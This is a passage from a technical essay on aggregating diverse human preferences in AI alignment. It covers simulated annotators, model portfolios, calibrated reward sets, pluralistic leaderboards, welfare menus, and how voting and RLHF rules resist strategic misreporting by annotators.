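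Simulated people also tend to be too moderate. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared simulated and real answers to a questionnaire on distrust of the health care system. The simulated answers followed the same general patterns for gender and age but varied much less. The paper suggests that models see few extreme views in training. A list built from such predictions would probably contain too many compromises, and people with strong views would appear content with them.

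Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found something similar when language models discussed 12 topics from citizens' assemblies in groups of five. Across 1,980 discussions, the groups started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Human participants' views usually move closer together as they deliberate, but the models' views moved further apart, and assigning them personas didn't restore the human pattern. Flechtner counts generative social choice among the projects that rely on models to integrate different views. The criticism only partly applies to generative social choice, because Fish and colleagues give the model each participant's own words and don't ask models to deliberate. It applies more strongly to systems that invent their participants. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, similarly criticise simulations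 that turn demographic traits into plausible behaviour without modelling the reasoning behind it.

Defenders think these problems can be solved. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes the main challenges as tractable, and Fish and colleagues point out that their theorem will apply more closely as models improve. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) shows that researchers can already use some human answers to correct simulated ones and get unbiased estimates for a whole population.

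That correction helps less with a list than with an opinion poll, because a proportional list depends on which people agree with one another. A model could estimate correctly that a third of annotators approve of declining and half approve of an overview, and still be wrong about how much the two groups overlap. The same paper found that predicting one individual's answer remained difficult, partly because the model cannot distinguish people with identical demographic profiles. Its data came from a health and nutrition survey, where answers also vary from day to day, so opinions on moral questions may be easier to predict.

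### Letting people vote on the result

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend having participants check the list by voting on the generated texts together with statements that other participants have written. The developer adopts the list only if none of those statements reveals a group that balanced justified representation should have protected. Otherwise, the developer repeats the process or makes a list from the statements people voted on. With this check, the model's mistakes can waste a round of voting, but they can't cause the developer to adopt a list that is less fair than one made from the participants' own statements.

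A chatbot can't hold a vote before every reply, so this approach relies on simulated people. Kraiczy and colleagues warn against using their selection method without accurate simulations and estimates of confidence, and leave open how it should treat groups that the simulations represent less accurately. A developer could at least ask the real people behind the simulations to rate the responses to a random sample of prompts, and publish the simulations' errors for each group. If the errors are much larger for one group, its quota of simulated people doesn't give it a fair share of the list.

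## Making a small set of models

A developer can list whole models instead of answers and give each user one of them. On the assisted-dying ballot, one model could give overviews, another could decline and point to sources, and a third could give an opinion with reasons. All 12 annotators would then have a model whose answer they accept. E's two supporters fall short of the quota, but giving them a model doesn't make the other ten worse off, because they never see its answers. The extra model does require more computing and testing by the developer.

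If annotators approve some models and not others, the Chamberlin–Courant rule finds the set of k models in which the most annotators approve at least one. Researchers who study sets of models usually allow for degrees of preference, and measure how far each user's best available model falls short of that user's ideal.

### One, two or three models

Suppose training can produce a model with any candour score x and caution score y between 0 and 1 that satisfy x² + y² = 1, so a model that scores higher on one scores lower on the other. A user who gives candour a weight of w and caution a weight of 1 − w values a model at wx + (1 − w)y. For each k, the table lists the best set of k models and how much value the worst-served user loses, as a share of the value that user would get from their ideal model.

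| k | Scores for candour and caution | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 29% |
| 2 | (0.92, 0.38), (0.38, 0.92) | 8% |
| 3 | (0.97, 0.26), (0.71, 0.71), (0.26, 0.97) | 3% |

With one model, someone who cares only about candour gets 0.71, against an ideal of 1. With two, that person gets 0.92, but a user who weights both qualities equally drops slightly, from 0.71 to 0.65, because neither model is the compromise. With three models (k = 3), one of them is the compromise again. Adding one model to the original compromise would leave users at one extreme with the same 29% shortfall, so a developer should choose k before training.

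### A portfolio of language models

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, call such a set a portfolio. They assume a reward function for each of d objectives, and describe a user by a weighting w, a set of d weights that add up to one. The value of a policy π to that user is

J(w, π) = Σ wᵢ · (average reward of π on objective i) − f(π)

where f is a penalty for moving away from the original model. A set of policies is an (ε, δ)-portfolio if, for every possible weighting, at least one policy in the set satisfies

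J(w, π) ≥ (1 − ε) · (best possible value for w) − δ

The two-model set above has ε = 0.08 and δ = 0. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose, PALM, has two settings, μ and α, which control how finely it covers the weightings. In the version of April 2026 it works as follows:

1. List the values 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on, up to 1.
2. Give one objective a weight of 1 and the others every combination of values from the list. Do this for each objective in turn, then rescale each weighting to add up to one.
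3. Train a policy for each weighting.
4. Check which weightings each policy covers, meaning that its value there is at least 1 − μ times the best.
5. Keep a small group of policies that together cover every weighting on the grid, for example by repeatedly adding the policy that covers the most uncovered ones.

Step 1 spaces the weights unevenly to avoid large relative errors in small weights. If the weights were 0.1 apart, a user with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 might get a model trained for 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the user's weight on the second objective. Steps proportional to the weight avoid this, but they become endlessly small near zero. PALM therefore takes proportional steps down to α and then a single step to zero.

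Covering the grid is enough because users with similar weightings value policies similarly. If moving to a nearby weighting changes the value of every policy by at most ξ, the old favourite may lose ξ and a rival may gain ξ. The old favourite is then at most 2ξ behind the new best policy. Kim and colleagues use this to prove that PALM's portfolio satisfies

- ε ≤ 4μ
- δ ≤ 2(dαR + μF)
- number of policies ≤ d · (2 + (2/μ) · log(1/α))^(d − 1)

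where R is the largest total reward that any policy earns across the objectives and F is the largest penalty. The limit on size doesn't depend on the number of users, but it grows very quickly with the number of objectives. With μ = 0.025 and α = 0.01, so that ε is at most 0.1, it is about 740 models for two objectives and 412,000 for three.

Far fewer models were enough in the experiments. The table gives the largest percentage shortfall across a sample of weightings for PALM and for same-size portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weightings.

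| Objectives | Models | PALM | Even | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and helpfulness in mathematics | 1 | 27.7% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| | 2 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| | 3 | 1.9% | 13.6% | 12.4% |
| | 4 | 1.1% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 2 | 7.0% | 13.7% | 68.3% |
| | 4 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 54.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 3 | 7.1% | 7.0% | 35.9% |
| | 5 | 1.5% | 14.3% | 31.2% |

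The researchers trained a separate model for each weighting only in the mathematics test. In the other tests, they blended the outputs of single-objective models as the text was generated, which takes much less computation but only approximates the result of training.

A later version of the paper reduces the amount of training needed. It uses the policies already trained to calculate an upper bound on how good the best policy for another weighting could be, and trains a new one only where the possible shortfall is too large. With four objectives and a grid of 14,911 weightings, this took 11 or 12 training runs. The largest shortfall with five models was then about 7%, compared with 15% for evenly spaced weightings. So a few models may still be enough when there are more objectives, though they fit less closely.

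A portfolio covers only the objectives that the developer has scored. Its guarantee also applies equally to every weighting of those objectives, regardless of how many users hold it. This protects people with unusual preferences, but may mean including a model for a combination that nobody wants.

The weights can also be a poor guide to a model's answers to moral questions. Kim and colleagues asked models trained for helpfulness and safety whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with all the weight on one objective answered that it depends on your perspective. With 30% of the weight moved to the other objective, the answer was that killing animals for fun is generally considered wrong. With 50% or 100% moved, the answer was that killing rabbits for fun is not wrong. A user who asks for a little more of one quality could therefore unintentionally get a different moral verdict.

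### Reward models that reproduce disagreement

Annotators' comparisons don't come with a list of objectives. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, look for a few weighted reward functions that together reproduce how annotators divide. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer one answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer y to y′, functions with 60% of the weight should score y higher. The developer then trains one model on each function. The method requires several annotators per pair, but no record of who they were.

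A set of k reward functions can be close to perfectly calibrated for any population. If we draw k annotators at random and use a reward function that matches each one's preferences, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every share is known.

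A set of reward functions can reproduce every pairwise result without matching the annotators' own rankings. The 23 annotators who ranked A, B and C in an earlier example gave five different rankings, but four reward functions with the weights below, in 23rds, reproduce all their pairwise results.

| Ranking | Annotators | Weight of the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 |
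| B, C, A | 9 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 6 |

Nine annotators put B first, but functions that favour B have a weight of only five. If the company trained a model on each function and assigned users to models in proportion to these weights, 43% of users would get a model that favours C, although only 26% of annotators put C first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't fix this, and suggest asking people to rank several answers or pick the best one.

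The training method adds one reward model at a time. The first learns from the share of annotators who preferred each answer rather than from the majority's choice. Each later model learns from the gap between the true shares and those the current set produces, and the procedure then resets all the weights.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with preferences simulated by models. They compared sets of these reward models with an ideal single function that always picks the majority's preferred answer, which is off by 40 points when preferences on a pair split 60–40. Sets of two to four had a lower squared error than this ideal on every dataset, and the gains levelled off at around six models. The models in each set also ranked new answers differently from one another. The comparison somewhat favours the sets, because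 a single function that must pick one answer can't represent a 60–40 split.

A calibrated set can contain a reward function that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited increase in error, but the guarantee is weak for divided populations. Under one choice of threshold, removing outliers could raise the average squared error from 0.01 to 0.09. If even the best single function disagrees with annotators more than 5% of the time, that threshold is so high that nothing counts as an outlier, so a developer would still have to inspect each model.

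### Picking several models from a leaderboard

If the models already exist, the task is to decide which few to show people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. Sixty per cent of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard also puts them in alphabetical order, so a user who tries the top three gets a, b and c, the three that 40% of users like least.

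The paper then constructs a second population with exactly the same head-to-head results, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A leaderboard that uses only those results can't distinguish the two populations.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. The top k models meet it if, for every other model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. This resembles justified representation, but uses rankings instead of approvals. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to each of the top three models, a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three fail. A leaderboard that starts with a and f passes at every length.

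Their method fills about half the places on the list, finds the users whom those models serve badly, fills about half the remaining places for them, and so on. Each user makes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k, the number of models on the list, and the platform chooses them based on earlier answers. The proof guarantees only that at most about 16/k of users prefer an excluded model to all those chosen. With 16 or fewer models, this bound would hold even if every user preferred the excluded model, so the theorem guarantees nothing for short lists.

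The simulations are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models from LMArena, the platform behind Chatbot Arena, and simulated users whose rankings clustered around the models' rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. When users stayed close to their cluster's ranking, the top four and top five on the Bradley–Terry leaderboard both failed the standard. Two versions of the new method passed at every list length. These clusters reflect differences between tasks, such as coding and writing, so the test shows little about how well the method would represent people with different values.

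### Who assigns users to models

All these guarantees concern the best model in the set for a given user, who may not get it. In the example with candour and caution, someone who cares only about candour gets 0.92 from the better of the two models and 0.38 from the other. If the developer assigns that person the wrong model more than 40% of the time, they would do better on average with the single compromise. Assigning the two models at random is worse than the compromise for every user, because it averages 0.65 on both objectives instead of 0.71. Halpern and colleagues recommend random draws mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself.

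Letting users choose a model removes the need to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest releasing a few models for people to try, since users can't easily predict what a change in weights will do. Trying three models is manageable, but many people may never switch from the default. Whoever sets the default then chooses for them, so the default should probably be the model that would do best if it were the only one released.

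### For and against several models

Several models can together satisfy a group of people that no single model can. They also make the differences between them explicit, whereas a model that adapts to each user may behave in ways that only that user sees. The public can examine three models more easily than millions of personal versions. A developer could instead instruct one model to take on different perspectives, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models often do this inconsistently or rely on stereotypes.

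Every extra model costs money to run and needs its own safety tests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that the cost and complexity of maintaining models grow roughly in proportion to their number. A fault in a model with few users may also take longer to find.

The social harm is harder to estimate. If supporters and opponents of assisted dying each use a model that shares their view, they may hear fewer arguments from the other side. Halpern and colleagues argue that a small set carries less risk of echo chambers than full personalisation, but their experiments don't measure this. A small set could even deepen the division if people came to see one model as their side's and another as their opponents'. Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, often safer than a calibrated set for highly contested subjects. The case for several models therefore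 seems strongest for matters such as length, tone and caution, and weaker for moral disputes.

### When there can be only one model

Groups can't each have their own model when a decision affects everyone at once. ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs health programmes for mothers and children, has a limited number of health workers to phone participants each week. A policy that favours older women leaves fewer calls for others, so each group can't have its own policy. A public service may also need to treat everyone alike, and separate models don't help people who object to an answer whichever model gives it.

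A portfolio can still serve as a menu for whoever makes the decision, as Kim, Moondra and colleagues show in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025). In this case the policies on the menu differ in how they balance the interests of different people. If a policy gives n people the positive utilities x₁ to xₙ, its p-mean is

((1/n) · Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula gives the average utility. As p falls, low utilities count for more. At p = 0 it gives the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, and at p = −∞ the utility of the worst-off person.

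Suppose model X gives six of the 12 annotators a utility of 1 and the other six 0.2, while model Y gives everyone 0.5.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Worst-off person (p = −∞) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

X is better when p is above about 0.35, and Y is better below that. Y always achieves at least 83% of the best value, so a decision-maker who accepts 80% needs only Y in the set. One who wants 90% for every p needs both.

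The algorithm starts at p = −ln n / ln(1/α), where α now stands for the required share of the best value. For 12 people and α = 0.9, that is about −24. The p-mean there is so close to the worst-off person's utility that one policy is good enough for all lower values of p. The algorithm finds the best policy at this starting point, then searches for a higher p up to which that policy still achieves at least the required share. It repeats this from the new p until it reaches 1. Each search is fairly simple because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. A policy is therefore good enough throughout an interval if its value at the lower end is at least α times the best value at the upper end.

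The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This limit doesn't depend on the number of people. For two of the tests, the table shows the share of the best value that each portfolio achieved at its worst p.

| Policies | Aid after a natural disaster (simulated) | ARMMAN's health calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% |
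| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% |

To build the five-policy portfolio for disaster aid, the algorithm had to find the best policy for 62 values of p. Another method did so only five times and achieved 92%. In a third test, with simulated taxis, an eight-policy portfolio did worse than a three-policy one (87% against 97%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. None of the tests involved a language model.

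The menu lets people compare how a few policies would affect each group instead of answering an abstract question about which p is right, though it doesn't settle that question. If an assistant must answer everyone the same way about assisted dying, for example, a representative panel could try the candidate models and choose one. The developer would first need utilities that can be compared between people, which approvals and pairwise choices don't provide.

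## Misreported feedback and the cost of preventing it

Every method described so far assumes that annotators report their real views. But an annotator who can guess how the developer will combine the feedback may get a better result by misreporting. Under a strategyproof rule, no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Few of the rules that make good short lists are strategyproof, and the ones that are do worse on something else, usually proportionality or average satisfaction.

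### Three worked cases

Conitzer and colleagues describe three annotators who would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. The first annotator reports 0 to pull the average down to 4, closer to their honest rating. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 whether that annotator reports 3 or 0. The median is strategyproof here, meaning no annotator can gain by misreporting, as long as each one only wants the final rating to be close to their honest rating.

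That condition fails when ratings are used to choose between answers. Suppose three annotators rate X at 7, 5 and 8, and Y at 8, 5 and 6. The medians are 7 for X and 6 for Y, so X wins, although the first annotator slightly prefers Y. If that annotator instead rates X at 0, X's median drops to 5 and Y wins.

The second case uses the 23 annotators who ranked A, B and C. The Borda count, which standard reward training follows, gave C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Nine annotators rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them misreport by swapping C and A, C falls to 23 points and B wins. In a dataset of comparisons, an annotator tells the same lie by choosing A whenever the pair is A and C.

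This is risky. If five of the nine try it, A rises to 25 points and wins, though all five like A least. Others can also misreport in response. Once two annotators have lied to help B, the two who rank C first, B second and A last could swap B and A to help C. A then wins with 24 points to C's 23 and B's 22, though all four who misreported like A least.

In the third case, three annotators choose a list of two behaviours by proportional approval voting (PAV), and their ballots are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a}. The lists {a, b} and {a, c} tie at 3.5. If the tie-break favours {a, c}, the first annotator gets only a of the two behaviours they approve. If they instead report only b, {a, b} beats {a, c} by 3 to 2.5, and they get both a and b.

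Misreporting can work even without a tie. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) gives an example with five annotators and three places. Three annotators approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. PAV picks a, b and c. If one of the last two reports approving only d, the list becomes a, b and d, everything that annotator wanted. This is called free-riding. The annotator relies on others to get the popular candidates onto the list and pretends to be worse off than they are.

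Free-riding also affects the assisted-dying ballot once it includes F, the short reply that all 12 annotators accept. PAV gives the same score, 17, to F with two overviews and to F with one overview and D. If the tie-break favours the two overviews, any one of D's supporters can hide their approval of F, and the list with D then leads by 16.5 to 16. If it favours D, any one supporter of the overviews can do the same, and the list with two overviews then leads by 16.67 to 16.5. If all 12 people reason this way, F loses every approval, and the list goes back to two overviews and D, with nothing that E's supporters accept. Annotators therefore have most reason to hide their approval of answers that nearly everyone accepts.

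### What no rule can achieve

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem has no general solution. Suppose a rule picks one winner from complete rankings without using chance, annotators may hold any ranking, and at least three candidates can win. If the rule is strategyproof, it always picks the favourite of one particular annotator.

A later theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz covers rules that return a set of winners of any size. Annotators must then compare sets, which optimists judge by their best member and pessimists by their worst. The theorem applies when there are at least three candidates and each would be the only winner under some rankings. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by misreporting, one particular annotator's first choice is always in the set. A rule that lists everybody's first choice meets these conditions, but the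 list isn't short if 12 annotators have 12 different favourites.

Neither theorem deals with approval ballots and a list of fixed length. Peters considers rules that always return a single list of k candidates, and asks for three things:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two ballots are either identical or have nothing in common. If at least n/k annotators approve only candidate c, then c is on the list.
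- **Weak efficiency.** If at least k candidates have some approval, the list contains none that nobody approves.
- **Strategyproofness.** By leaving approved candidates off their ballot, an annotator can't get a list that keeps every approved candidate they would have had and adds another.

These requirements are weak. The first is weaker than justified representation, and the third covers only one kind of lie, hiding approvals. Peters proved that no rule meets all three if k is at least 3, n is a multiple of k, and m is greater than k. The assisted-dying ballot, with 12 annotators, three places and five answers, meets these conditions. A weakly efficient rule that guarantees D a place on ballots like this one must therefore be open to free-riding on some ballot, though not necessarily on this one.

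### How the proof works

The core of the proof needs only three annotators, three places and four candidates. If the ballots are ab, c and d, proportionality gives c and d a place each. The third place goes to a or b, and by symmetry we can suppose it goes to a. We then change the ballots in two steps.

1. The second annotator approves a as well as c. A short separate argument shows that d keeps its place. The list must still be a, c and d, because on any other list with d the second annotator would have only one of a and c, and could get both by reporting c alone.
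2. The first annotator approves only b. Proportionality now gives b and d a place each. The third place can't go to a, because the first annotator would then have had a reason to hide a in step 1, where they had a but not b. The list is therefore b, c and d.

Repeating these two steps with different annotators forces the rule's choice on one set of ballots after another.

| First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | List |
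|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | c | d | a, c, d |
| b | a, c | d | b, c, d |
| b | a | c, d | a, b, d |
| b | a, d | c | a, b, c |
| b | d | a, c | b, c, d |
| b | c, d | a | a, b, d |
| b | c | a, d | a, b, c |

If the first annotator in the last row approves a as well as b, the list must still be a, b and c, by the reasoning of step 1. The third annotator approves a and d but gets only a. If they leave a off their ballot, the ballots match the first row and the list becomes a, c and d, which includes both behaviours they approve. The rule is therefore not strategyproof after all.

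Peters found the argument by computer. One program encoded proportionality and strategyproofness as a logical formula, with a variable for each list the rule might choose on each set of ballots. A second program, a SAT solver, showed that no assignment of values satisfies the formula. Peters then extended the result by hand to longer lists, more candidates and more annotators. Weak efficiency became one of the conditions in 2020, after readers found a gap in that extension.

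### Cases the theorem leaves out

Ordinary approval voting meets all three demands for a list of one, because proportionality then only concerns candidates that everybody approves. It also works for a list of two if the number of annotators is odd. Any group of at least n/2 annotators is then a majority, and so are the supporters of the most approved candidate. Two majorities always share a member, so somebody in the group approves something on the list. With an even number of annotators and at least four candidates, the three demands conflict again if annotators may submit any false ballot and the rule must represent every group of n/2 annotators who submit identical ballots and share no approved candidate with anyone else.

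When n isn't a multiple of k, the solver found suitable rules for small numbers, but Peters knew of no short description of them. Recruiting a 13th annotator so that n isn't a multiple of three probably wouldn't help a developer much. The Droop quota is a slightly more generous standard, under which a candidate must be chosen if more than n/(k + 1) people approve only that candidate. Peters shows that under this standard the conflict holds for every n of at least k², which means nine or more annotators for a list of three.

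In *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) found that proportionality and strategyproofness can still conflict when one item may fill several places, as might make sense if the places determine how often the assistant gives each answer. The conflict remains for any rule that treats annotators alike, if k is at least 3, m is greater than k and n is a multiple of 2k. They had reason to hope otherwise, because the two properties are compatible when the outcome is a set of probabilities. Their result uses a stronger version of strategyproofness, which rules out every kind of false ballot. The smallest proof they could extract involves 635 sets of ballots, too many for a person to check, so they verified it with a separate program.

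The difficulty disappears when the number of places on the list is a multiple of the number of annotators, because each annotator can fill an equal share of them. With 12 annotators and 12 places, each fills one place, so nobody has a reason to lie and the list is exactly proportional. If there are only three places, the annotators have to share them, and each has a reason to leave the popular items for others to support.

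### Which rules annotators can exploit

Annotators gain nothing by misreporting under approval voting because it counts each candidate separately. A false report can only hurt candidates they accept or help candidates they don't. The same is true of a fixed threshold, such as listing everything that half the annotators approve. Both rules fail the proportionality requirement, so Peters's theorem doesn't rule them out.

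The argument holds only if annotators only distinguish acceptable from unacceptable. Suppose the list has one place and the three overviews tie with six approvals each. An annotator who finds all three acceptable but likes C best can approve only C, which then wins by 6 to 5. This would be hard to call a lie, because nobody else can tell whether that person raised their standard for "acceptable" for the occasion or was always that strict. Describing the standard in the question and removing near-duplicate candidates make this less tempting.

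Other rules can be exploited even if annotators have no such finer preferences. The table shows how this can happen on the ballot that includes F.

| Rule | Who can gain | How |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting or a fixed threshold | Nobody | |
| List every candidate with more than half the highest number of approvals | Any one of the overviews' supporters | Honest ballots list only F. Hiding F lowers the bar from 6 to 5.5, and all three overviews join the list |
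| Chamberlin–Courant | Any one of D's supporters, if the tie-break had chosen F and two overviews | Once they hide F, only lists with D cover all 12 annotators |
| Method of equal shares, raising all budgets to fill the list | The overviews' six supporters together | They hide F and leave the others to pay for it, so a second overview takes D's place |

Adding false approvals can also help an annotator under PAV. Peters remarks that it never does, but a construction by Delemazure and colleagues is a counterexample. Ten annotators choose two of the answers p, q, r and s. One approves p and q, one approves only r, and two approve each of the pairs p and r, p and s, q and r, and q and s. PAV picks p and q with a score of 9.5. If the annotator who approves only r falsely approves s as well, then r and s also score 9.5, and a tie-break in their favour puts r on the list.

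Chamberlin–Courant, which covers as many annotators as possible, prevents at least this kind of lie. Someone who approves nothing on the list already counts as uncovered, so they can't reduce the list's coverage by misreporting. They also can't raise the coverage of a list they would prefer, because their honest ballot already counts them as covered by it. Delemazure and colleagues prove that Chamberlin–Courant is the only Thiele method that protects against lies by unrepresented annotators and includes an answer whenever n/k people approve only that answer. They argue that people with nothing on the list are especially likely to lie, because they have no place on it to lose. The greedy version of the rule, which a developer with many candidates would probably have to use, lacks this protection.

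Nash learning, which aims for a maximal lottery, isn't strategyproof either. The lottery for the 23 annotators gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Only 12 of the 23 prefer A to B. If one of the four who rank A first, B second and C last instead reports preferring B to A, B beats both rivals and the lottery always picks it. That annotator gains if B's value to them is more than three quarters of the way from C's to A's, because they then prefer the certainty of B to the original lottery.

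### Reward training with strategic annotators

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the trained policy. Each annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features. Annotators misreport when they answer comparisons as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward.

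Suppose one annotator cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Answer X has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer Y has (0.75, 0). The total reward is 1 for X and 0.75 for Y, so X wins if both annotators report honestly. If the first annotator claims to dislike the second feature and reports weights of (1, −1), X's total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. The first annotator's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0.

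MaxMin-RLHF, a method that protects the worst-off annotator, has the same problem, because rules that give priority to people who are badly off also reward people for appearing badly off. If the second annotator's weights are (0.5, 0.5) and both annotators report honestly, the method picks X, which gives each of them 0.5. With the same false report, the first annotator appears to get nothing from X, so the method switches to Y to help them.

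Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest annotator makes an existing method pick an answer that is nearly worthless to everyone, including the liar. The method fits each annotator's reward separately and maximises a cautious estimate of the average. The dishonest annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that in truth matters to nobody, so the method picks an answer rich in that feature. The liar still gains slightly, because the alternative is even worse for them. The case requires the honest annotators to have weak preferences, each only 1/(n − 1) as strong as the one the liar claims. Scaling every annotator's weights to the same length would block this lie, but would also discard real differences in how much people care.

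A fully strategyproof method may do no better. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with n annotators, any such method achieves in the worst case at most 1/n of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. For 12 annotators, that is about 8%. The proof turns a training method into a voting rule, then applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem and a version of it for rules that use chance. Under that version, the only strategyproof rules are mixtures of rules that follow one annotator and rules that choose between two fixed candidates.

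To see how a fraction as small as 1/n arises, suppose each of the 12 annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the rest, and all 12 share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. Any rule that follows one annotator, even one drawn at random, picks that annotator's favourite and gives an average of about 1/12. If there are many candidates, a rule restricted to two fixed ones will usually miss the shared second choice too. Real annotators rarely disagree this completely about their first choices, so the loss should ordinarily be much smaller, but the bound holds for every method in which annotators can't gain by lying.

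### Taking the median of annotators' weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method under which lying gains little. They call it the pessimistic median of maximum likelihood estimates, and it has four steps:

1. From each annotator's comparisons, estimate that person's weights separately.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region that very probably contains the weights the annotator reported.
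3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median separately for each feature. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable median in the set.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three annotators give candour weights of 2, 1 and −5, the average is about −0.7 and the median is 1. The third annotator could report −100 without changing the median.

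This protection depends on the strong assumption that the developer can set the policy's average level of each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The policy then maximises every feature whose median weight is positive and minimises every feature whose median weight is negative, so annotators in effect vote for or against each feature separately. The assumption fails for the models in the portfolio example in which more candour means less caution.

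Write q for the number of comparisons each annotator makes and d for the number of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proofs give two bounds:

- An annotator gains at most about κ · √(d/q) by misreporting.
- The average reward falls short of the best by at most about √(d/n) + κ\* · n · √(d/q).

Here κ measures how well that annotator's comparisons cover every policy the developer might end up with, and κ\* measures how well the annotators' comparisons cover the best policy. The first bound needs the broader coverage because an annotator who lies could steer training towards any policy.

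Annotators can still gain from misreporting because the developer estimates the weights from a limited number of noisy choices. An annotator who mildly favours candour might seem by chance to oppose it, and exaggerating reduces that risk. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per annotator halves the possible gain. The second bound is harder to keep small because its last term grows with the number of annotators. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep that term from growing, or about eight times as many in total.

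The term √(d/n) shrinks as annotators are added, but only if the median of people's weights is close to the average. The proof derives this from an assumption that extreme weights are rare, which isn't enough for a lopsided population. Suppose 60% of people give candour a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, no matter how many people the developer asks. The method would make the model as candid as possible, even though candour lowers average satisfaction. The median keeps people from exaggerating by ignoring how strongly they feel, which can lower average satisfaction when a minority cares much more than the majority.

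### Voting on each choice separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid the impossibility theorems by splitting the decision up. They assume that the deployed model faces a known range of questions, each a choice between two answers, and that each person's utility is again a weighted sum of features. They summarise the model by its expected impact,

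ψ = E[ α · (p − 1/2) ]

where α is the difference between the two answers' features and p is the probability that the model picks the first. The average runs over all the questions. Multiplying ψ by a person's weights shows how much better off the model leaves that person than a coin toss would.

This total is a sum over separate questions, so no one loses by voting honestly. In what the paper calls voting by issues, each question goes to a vote that counts only which side each person takes, and extra support for an answer never makes it less likely to win. Voting for the answer one likes less therefore can't help, and exaggerating has no effect. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it requires at least three candidates, and each question has only two answers.

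One such rule is a random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Despite the name, nobody has lasting control. The developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person, because a single model that answers with the right amount of randomness can have exactly or almost exactly the same expected impact.

On the original assisted-dying ballot, drawing an annotator at random for each reply would produce an overview half the time, D a third of the time and E a sixth of the time, the same mixture that satisfied every group's veto over policies. This method gives annotators no reason to misreport their preferences. However, it is proportional only over many conversations, and a single user may see an answer they find unacceptable.

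Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if annotators choose without noise and the training questions match those in deployment, ordinary reward training on everyone's comparisons has the same expected impact as a vote on each question, and is therefore strategyproof. The two annotators in the Borda example could still gain by choosing A over C because of what happened after the reward model was fitted. If the deployed model chooses between A and C in proportion to the fitted preferences, their lie only makes it pick A more often, which they dislike. If reinforcement learning instead pushes the model towards the single highest-scoring answer, their lie determines which answer scores highest. A chatbot also chooses among countless possible answers rather than between two, so the guarantee may not carry over to real use.

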